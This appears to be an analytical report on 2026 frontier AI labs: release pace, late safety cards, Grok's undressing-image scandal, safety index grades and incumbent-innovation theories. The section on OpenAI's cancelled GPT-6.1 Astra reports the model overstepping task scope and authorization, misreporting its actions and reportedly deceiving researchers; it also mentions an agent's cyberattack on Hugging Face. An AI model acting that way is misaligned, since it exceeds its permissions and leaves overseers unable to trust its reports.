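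Speed can also hurt quality. Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol complained of unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks that the models abandoned too soon, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI thought that some testers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, they tested a different version from the one that went on sale. The same problem could affect outside safety testers if a company keeps changing a model until launch.

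### Why the causation may run the other way

A lab can release models often only if they are good enough to release. Google had a long gap in 2026 because Gemini 3.5 Pro wasn't good enough, and Meta went a year without a flagship after Behemoth failed. In both cases, research problems disrupted the release schedule, and releasing on time would have meant releasing a weak model.

A successful model can also speed up the next release. Anthropic reports that, before Fable 5.2 went on sale, the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If a good coding model also speeds up work on its successor, release pace and capability reinforce each other.

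Some release intervals reflect government intervention rather than the labs' speed. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had also made Anthropic restrict Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers three days after launch and restored it at the start of July. The table treats Fable 5 as continuously on sale, which makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should.

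Tracking one company over time is more informative than comparing companies, because fewer other circumstances change. Meta updated Muse Spark about once a month in the summer of 2026 but only kept up with the leaders. Google released Flash models in quick succession but still ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis' index in September. xAI gained ground between April and August while releasing faster, but it had also changed its base model and training data.

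Skipping one flagship release seems to do a company little harm when its research is going well. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but canceled it because of the model's behavior, not because its research had stalled. It continued that research and kept releasing smaller models, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record on Epoch's index.

Whether release pace tracks quality across the companies depends on how pace is measured. In the September data, Epoch's index ranked the makers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, in that order. Ranking them by median interval between releases gives a correlation with that order of about –0.1, which is essentially no relationship. Ranking them by the average age of their flagships gives 0.9, because only Google and xAI change places. Only five of the 120 possible orders would match this well or better, so a random order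 would do so about 4% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the 4% suggests, because flagship age was the second measure tried. With so few companies, a single good or bad year at one of them can also reverse the result.

Revenue is even less closely tied to the time between releases. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, when the company released only one flagship model, Opus 4.6. Buyers were probably responding more to what its coding tools could do by then than to the number of launches.

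### Safety documents that came late

AI companies usually publish a model card or system card with a major model. The card describes how they tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and what safeguards they added. Outsiders can't check a company's safety claims without it, and it is most useful before millions of people are using the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all six companies in the table signed voluntary commitments to assess severe risks and be open about how they do so.

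Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It published a short one 22 days later and added more detail on dangerous capabilities in late April. Google had called the first release experimental, although subscribers and developers could already use it. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul safety commitments, which Google denied. Google may well have run most of the safety tests before the launch despite publishing the card late, but nobody outside the company could tell, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing one.

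xAI was slower. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler in public replies on X. xAI apologized and blamed a change to the system's instructions. It published no safety document for Grok 4 until August 20, six weeks after launch, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it for this. xAI had also promised to finish its company-wide safety framework by May and missed that date by more than three months.

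OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That distinction is defensible, but it lets the developer decide which models need a public account of their risks.

### Grok's image scandal

In the last days of 2025, X users found they could post a woman's photo, ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and get the edited picture as a public reply. Some of the people in the photos were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so both totals are uncertain, especially the one for children.

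xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, 2026, California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission opened a case later that month.

Haste is only part of the explanation. xAI introduced its main restrictions in about two weeks, so it could have built them before launch with little delay. But it had marketed Grok as more permissive than its rivals and had offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content since the previous summer, so a slower release under the same policy might have had the same result.

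### The release OpenAI called off

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September 2026. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope and authorization of a task, or for telling users what it had done (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*). The press nevertheless described the reason as security. The model did worse on OpenAI's alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, which it would have replaced. Gangwar relays a report that it had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

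Jain described a trade-off that makes this kind of fault hard to train away. Users dislike an agent that gives up at the first obstacle, so developers reward persistence. But an agent rewarded for persistence may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor but more inclined to overstep.

The decision shows that a leader will sometimes hold back a model it could have sold. OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful. In July it had disclosed that an agent running on its models was behind a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and promised to reassess how it develops frontier models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Days before the cancellation, it revealed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, and another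 incident would have been very damaging. The Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI had not released, and canceling a launch does not reduce the risk from unreleased models.

A company can delay its own model, but agreeing with competitors to slow down is legally risky. A lawsuit reported that month accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking antitrust law by making such an agreement.

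### What the AI Safety Index measures

The most detailed comparison of the companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, not including Microsoft, on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators and gave a letter grade for each area. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points.

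| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Overall, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
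| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that would stop a release if a model crossed one of xAI's own risk thresholds. Meta moved from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The reviewers were still critical of how it treats dissenting staff, because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that undermined its whistleblower policy.

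These grades mostly measure how a company is run and what it publishes. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't certify how safely a given model behaves in use. A company that writes thorough documents will do well in information sharing even if its models misbehave. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The institute that runs the index also campaigns for stricter control of AI. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's second place doesn't reflect the most serious incident the company has disclosed.

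In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) criticizes Anthropic's first place, citing a Washington Post report connecting its technology with a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that a human had made the final decision. The reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work but still ranked the company first, so the ranking is best read as a comparison among companies that all did badly.

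### Do companies that are behind cut more corners?

The overall grades support the suspicion. The three companies with the best record on capability since 2025 also have the three highest grades, while Meta and xAI trail on both. xAI's grade fell from D to F during a period in which its models lost ground and most of its founders left. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) had already reported that Meta and xAI were among the labs with the worst grades for existential safety. A company trying to catch up is tempted to spend its researchers' time on capability and write the safety documents later.

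The timing of the incidents doesn't fit that story well. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety document, the model was within a point of the record on Epoch's index, closer than any xAI model since. Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the top of LMArena's chat leaderboard while its model card was still missing. Both companies neglected documentation when their models were at or near the top. Google was more cautious in 2026, when it was clearly behind, and released Gemini 4 in stages. Mills suggests that the extra time may look better given OpenAI's trouble with its agents. Meta improved its grade while its models still trailed.

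Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, according to the index's reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. This protects a careful lab from being overtaken by a careless one, but it can also give companies a reason to relax their standards when a competitor's are low.

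Counting incidents would not resolve this, because the leaders' agents do more work and can do more damage. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases of misbehavior by their agents in September. Those numbers partly reflect how many agents they run and how closely they monitor them, and a lab that kept poor records would report fewer cases.

xAI's poor record is better explained by choices its managers made than by its place in the race. It was late with its documents when its models were strong and had almost no safety staff when they were weak, and it sold permissiveness as a feature throughout. Meta was about as far behind in the summer of 2026 and earned twice xAI's score.

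## Is being a large, established company itself the handicap?

Search profits probably helped delay Google's first chatbot, and Microsoft's way of organizing and selling Office shaped Copilot. But having an old business to protect doesn't explain Google's weakness in coding, and xAI fell behind with hardly any old business. It also isn't clear that the giants are losing financially. Amazon has no leading model either, yet its cloud division made $17.8 billion in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

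### Four theories and what they predict

Three classic theories hold that established companies handle new inventions badly. *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) argued that a company with existing profits gains less from an invention that replaces them. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) argued that well-run companies miss products that start out worse because they listen to their best customers. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) blamed the habits a company builds around an existing product, which mislead its engineers when the parts have to fit together differently. Teece (1986) predicted nearly the opposite, that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit often goes to whoever owns the distribution and manufacturing.

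| | Google | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Delays a chatbot that replaces searches | Delays tools that reduce the number of Office users | Has little reason to delay | Has no reason to delay |
| Christensen | Leads in costly improvements, misses products that start out worse | The same | The same | Can start with customers the giants neglect |
| Henderson and Clark | Has the parts but combines them in old ways | The same | The same | Can organize around the new product |
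| Teece | Profits from others' inventions through Search and its cloud | Profits through Office and its cloud | Profits through its apps | Has only X to sell through |

### Did search advertising slow Google?

Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to an outsider who licenses it to a competitive industry. Let P be the monopolist's profit before the invention and P′ its profit afterward. For a large enough improvement,

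outsider's gain = P′

monopolist's gain = P′ − P

The monopolist was already earning P, so it gains only the difference between its new profit and P. With a smaller improvement, the old method limits what an outsider can charge, but the outsider still gains more than the monopolist. In a hypothetical market, for example, customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make.

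| Cost per unit after the invention | Outsider's gain | Monopolist's gain | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $400 | $225 | $175 | 1.8 |
| $10 | $2,025 | $1,625 | $400 | 1.2 |

The monopolist's disadvantage is larger in dollars for the big invention but much smaller in proportion. Google's search profits should therefore have held it back most in 2022, when nobody knew how much a chatbot could earn.

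The argument assumes that nobody else can enter the market with an invention of their own. That stopped being true for Google when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google could then lose searches to a chatbot whether or not it had its own, and it declared its "code red". *Disruptive Timing* uses a mathematical model to show how a newcomer can time its entry so that the established company responds late or never, but OpenAI's launch seems to have made Google move faster.

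Fear of replacing its own products can still slow a company that faces newcomers. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) found that this fear explains at least 57% of the innovation gap between established and new makers of hard disk drives, even though the established makers had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. But *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have more reason to invent than a competitor does when the invention is a new and better product rather than a cheaper way to make the old one.

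Protecting its existing profits is a plausible reason for Google's delay in 2022, as is its worry about made-up answers. But it doesn't explain well why Google struggled in 2026, because Google was weakest in coding, and a coding agent takes almost nothing away from search advertising.

The damage to Google's search business has also been slow to arrive. People clicked on ads on Google's own sites and apps 8% more often in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and advertisers paid 4% more per click, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together, these increases imply growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04), which matches the reported growth in search revenue. Click growth is slowing, since clicks had risen 11% over the first nine months, but the business Google was protecting is still growing four years after ChatGPT's release.

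### Did Office pricing shape Copilot?

Microsoft charges for Office by the employee, so AI that lets its customers employ fewer people could reduce its sales. Stratechery named this as the way AI might disrupt Microsoft 365. The job losses would have to be very large, though. Suppose Office costs $40 per employee per month and Copilot adds $30. A customer with 100 employees pays $4,000 without Copilot. With Copilot, Microsoft takes in more as long as the customer keeps at least 58 of them:

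4,000 / (40 + 30) ≈ 57.1

If the customer cut 20 jobs, it would still pay $5,600. This calculation leaves out Microsoft's cost of running Copilot, but it suggests that fear of losing Office sales was a weak reason to hold Copilot back. Businesses also bought more Office seats in 2026.

A flat fee also suits agents badly, and Microsoft did not start charging for them by use until September 2026. Amazon's cloud division already charged mostly by use, so, as Stratechery pointed out, it could gain if AI startups took customers from software companies that charge per user.

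### Products that start out worse

Christensen collected the specifications of every disk drive model that manufacturers introduced between 1975 and 1994. Established companies led every change that gave existing customers more of what they wanted, however difficult or expensive it was. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on one new kind of read-write head. But the established companies lost their lead to smaller drives made from ordinary parts. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, compared with 60 for an 8-inch drive, and cost four times as much per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no use for the 5.25-inch drive, but it was small and light enough for a desktop computer.

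The first ChatGPT fits this pattern fairly well. It was less reliable than a search engine for checking facts, but it could draft a letter. Later frontier models are more like the expensive read-write heads, because they cost a lot to develop and do better at what customers already want. Christensen's evidence suggests that Google, Microsoft and Meta should have led in building them.

Coding agents don't fit Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation either. The World Economic Forum's *What is disruptive innovation?* (2016) summarizes his 2015 restatement, in which a disruptive newcomer starts at the bottom of the market or with customers nobody serves. Claude Code won over demanding professional programmers, whom GitHub Copilot already served.

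Sood and Tellis object that disruption theory lacks precise definitions and a model that can make predictions. In mid-2025, Stratechery classed AI as disruptive for Google but as a natural improvement for Apple, Meta and Amazon's cloud. Yet Google, the most threatened of the four, is the only one that has held the record on Epoch's index since then. Google also started with the strongest research, so this isn't a clean test of the theory.

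xAI seems to contradict all the theories that blame established companies' old business. It doesn't quite, because they explain why old companies struggle and don't promise that new ones succeed. Of the 129 companies that entered the disk drive industry after 1976, 109 had failed by 1995. What xAI does undermine is the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic lead because they are young. Inflection and Character.AI were young too, and both lost their leaders to the giants. Anyone who compares the giants only with the two most successful startups will overrate youth.

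### Old habits and new combinations

Henderson and Clark explain that a company that makes large ceiling fans understands the blades and motors in a small portable fan but may still design a bad one, because the parts affect each other differently in a small space. Experienced engineers know whom to consult, which information to ignore and which solution to try first. These habits save time until the connections between the parts change, and then the engineers may not notice that they are discussing the wrong things. In the 1970s, one carmaker had traditional methods for designing hoods that worked with its old steel, "although no one knew quite why". When it used them to design a hood in a new, thinner steel, the hood vibrated with the engine.

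Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on chips, using data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and more than a hundred interviews. The way the machines' parts fitted together changed four times, and each time a newcomer took the lead.

Of the four companies, Microsoft best fits the idea that being large and established is a handicap. It had access to a leading model, customers' files and the Office programs, but its divided Copilot teams and its reliance on OpenAI's models made it slow to combine them well. Google had a similar problem in 2022, when its two AI labs worked separately.

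Meta's trouble with Llama 4 resembles the carmaker's. Worked examples, a standard part of post-training, became a hindrance once Meta relied more on reinforcement learning. Zuckerberg's decision to start a small separate lab also fits this theory, since newcomers can organize around the new design from the start.

However, OpenAI had old habits too, after years of building models that answered without long reasoning, and it still released the first reasoning model. The theory explains well why change was slow inside Microsoft, but it doesn't explain why one experienced lab changed before another.

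### Founder control and focus

In August 2026, the newsletter MBI Deep Dives noticed that founders ran nearly all the developers at the top of Artificial Analysis' index. Alphabet was the exception, though its founders still control it. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, all run by hired managers, were missing from the list. The newsletter attributes this to the financial risk of building a frontier model, which costs a great deal and may never pay off. In its view, founders have the votes and the trust of investors to take that risk, while managers find it easier to justify data centers for paying customers.

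That is a reasonable account of who tries to build a frontier model. It is much weaker as an account of who succeeds.

| Position in August 2026 | Founder in charge | Founders in control, manager in charge | Manager in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | OpenAI, Anthropic | – | – |
| Behind, but on the list | Meta, xAI | Google | – |
| Not on the list | – | – | Microsoft, Amazon, Apple |

If the three companies missing from the list were a random three of these eight, the chance that they would be exactly the three without founder control would be 1 in 56, or about 2%. If Google is counted as manager-led, since Pichai runs it, the chance that all three would come from the four manager-led companies rises to 4 in 56, or 7%. One debatable label thus makes the pattern much less striking, and the newsletter described the pattern only after the ranking was known. The evidence from the two leaders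 is weaker still, because two companies picked at random would both come from the five under founder control 36% of the time.

Results also change while the same founder stays in charge. Zuckerberg ran Meta through the success of Llama 3 and the failure of Llama 4. Musk ran xAI when it nearly caught the leaders and when it fell behind again. OpenAI's board fired Altman, a co-founder, in November 2023 and took him back within days, so he hardly had the secure control that the argument depends on.

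Explaining success by focus on one product has similar problems. Anthropic's focus on coding looks wise now because coding became so valuable. Google focused on chat and search in 2025, and its own engineers now call that the mistake. Inflection was also focused, with one chatbot, as was xAI, which had little besides Grok before it took over X. OpenAI, meanwhile, sells a consumer chatbot, a coding agent and business tools, and it hired the former Apple designer Jony Ive's team to work on devices. A fair test would need a measure of focus chosen in advance, such as the share of a lab's research computing that goes to one kind of task, but labs seldom publish such figures.

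### Profiting from other companies' models

Teece's classic case is the CT scanner. The British company EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. General Electric could copy the machine and already had the sales, training and repair staff that hospitals needed. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, Teece adds that such assets matter little until an industry has settled on a basic design.

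AI models haven't reached that point. The most important skill shifted from chat to reasoning to coding agents within about three years, so a company that copied the leaders often arrived after they had moved on. Distribution is also less scarce than it was for medical scanners, because anyone can install ChatGPT in a minute. Computing power is scarce, however, and its owners are already taking a large share of the labs' revenue. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) also argues that the pioneers of very widely useful technologies usually capture only a tiny fraction of their value, and suggests that AI may become such a technology. Google has already had that experience with the Transformer, which it invented.

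Amazon is the clearest example of a company that profits from other companies' models. Stratechery rated Amazon's own models "poor" in mid-2025, but the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, sells outside models, including Anthropic's, through its Bedrock service. In October 2026, Amazon said that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the earnings call. Anthropic also designs some of its software for Amazon's Trainium chips. Stratechery considered Amazon's partnership with Anthropic more stable than Microsoft's with OpenAI because Anthropic had no strong consumer product and was content to have Amazon as a supplier.

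Apple has spent far less on AI and pays Google for the models behind Siri. It can wait because people use rival AI apps on iPhones. Stratechery compares Apple with Microsoft in the early years of the internet. People went online on Windows PCs then, but the internet prepared the way for the smartphone, which Microsoft missed. In the longer term, Apple could lose in the same way if people start using AI mainly through some other device.

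### Owning part of a rival

Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic. Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in the third quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Alphabet gained $99 billion on its holdings in SpaceX, Anthropic and other companies in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). That was more than twice Alphabet's total operating profit in the following quarter, when similar holdings lost $8.7 billion. Most of these gains and losses are changes in the shares' value, not cash.

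A stake in Anthropic and a contract to supply its computing together reduce what Google loses when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini. If a customer spends $100 on Gemini and the service costs Google $32 to run, Google keeps $68. If the customer switches to Claude and Anthropic pays Google $50 of the $100 for computing, Google earns $18 at Google Cloud's current operating margin of 36%. A 10% stake in Anthropic would add $5, Google's share of the remaining $50, for a total of $23.

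Google would lose $45 on every $100 of sales that moved to Claude, but it wouldn't have to pay for a leading model of its own. If staying at the frontier cost $20 billion a year, Gemini would need to win about $44 billion a year in sales that would otherwise go to Claude. Except for the margin, the inputs to this calculation are invented. SemiAnalysis estimated Gemini's sales at $12 billion a year in the summer of 2026, though Gemini is also valuable to Google inside Search. Still, the calculation shows why a manager might accept coming second.

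### Are these companies failing at all?

Xinhua's figures for the third quarter of 2026 look nothing like failure.

| Cloud business | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating profit | Operating profit a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $45.98 billion | 39% | $17.77 billion | $11.43 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.71 billion | 103% | $11.12 billion | $3.59 billion |

Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses together earned $13.9 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025. Anthropic's revenue, before costs, was running at about $7.5 billion a quarter at the end of March. That revenue has grown since, and the cloud businesses also sell a lot of ordinary storage and databases, so the comparison overstates Amazon and Google's advantage. But renting out computers and selling other companies' models can clearly earn more than many frontier models do.

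Meta, by contrast, makes money from AI through better recommendations and advertising, according to Zuckerberg, and neither depends on having the best chatbot. Its revenue rose by about $13 billion in the same quarter. Zuckerberg also told investors that Meta had received offers for its computing power "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". MBI Deep Dives accepts that Meta's existing business can do well without a frontier model, but regards most of the new AI businesses Zuckerberg described as barely started.

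Profits look better than cash flow because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years. Amazon's operating margin was its highest ever, according to Amazon (2026), yet its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion. It expects to spend $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), and Alphabet's had dropped more than 10% the day before.

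The companies also depend on AI labs that may not keep growing. Google has $567.7 billion of signed orders still to fulfill, but Rijo reports that Alphabet has promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other supplies. It has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' data centers and power equipment. MBI Deep Dives warned that a lot of new computing power would come into use within two years and might then be much harder to rent out.

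The giants' share of the profit depends on how long any lab can stay ahead. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most companies using several. He has an interest in that outcome, since Amazon would sell many of them. If he is right, the labs would have to compete on price, and the owners of chips and customer relationships would do well, much as Teece predicted. If one or two labs instead kept a lead that customers would pay for, they could negotiate to pay the giants less and reserve their strongest models for their own products.

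Google, Meta and Microsoft all still train their own models, so they aren't relying entirely on Jassy's forecast. Even Amazon is building what Jassy calls a frontier model, partly to control its costs and partly to decide what the model should be good at.
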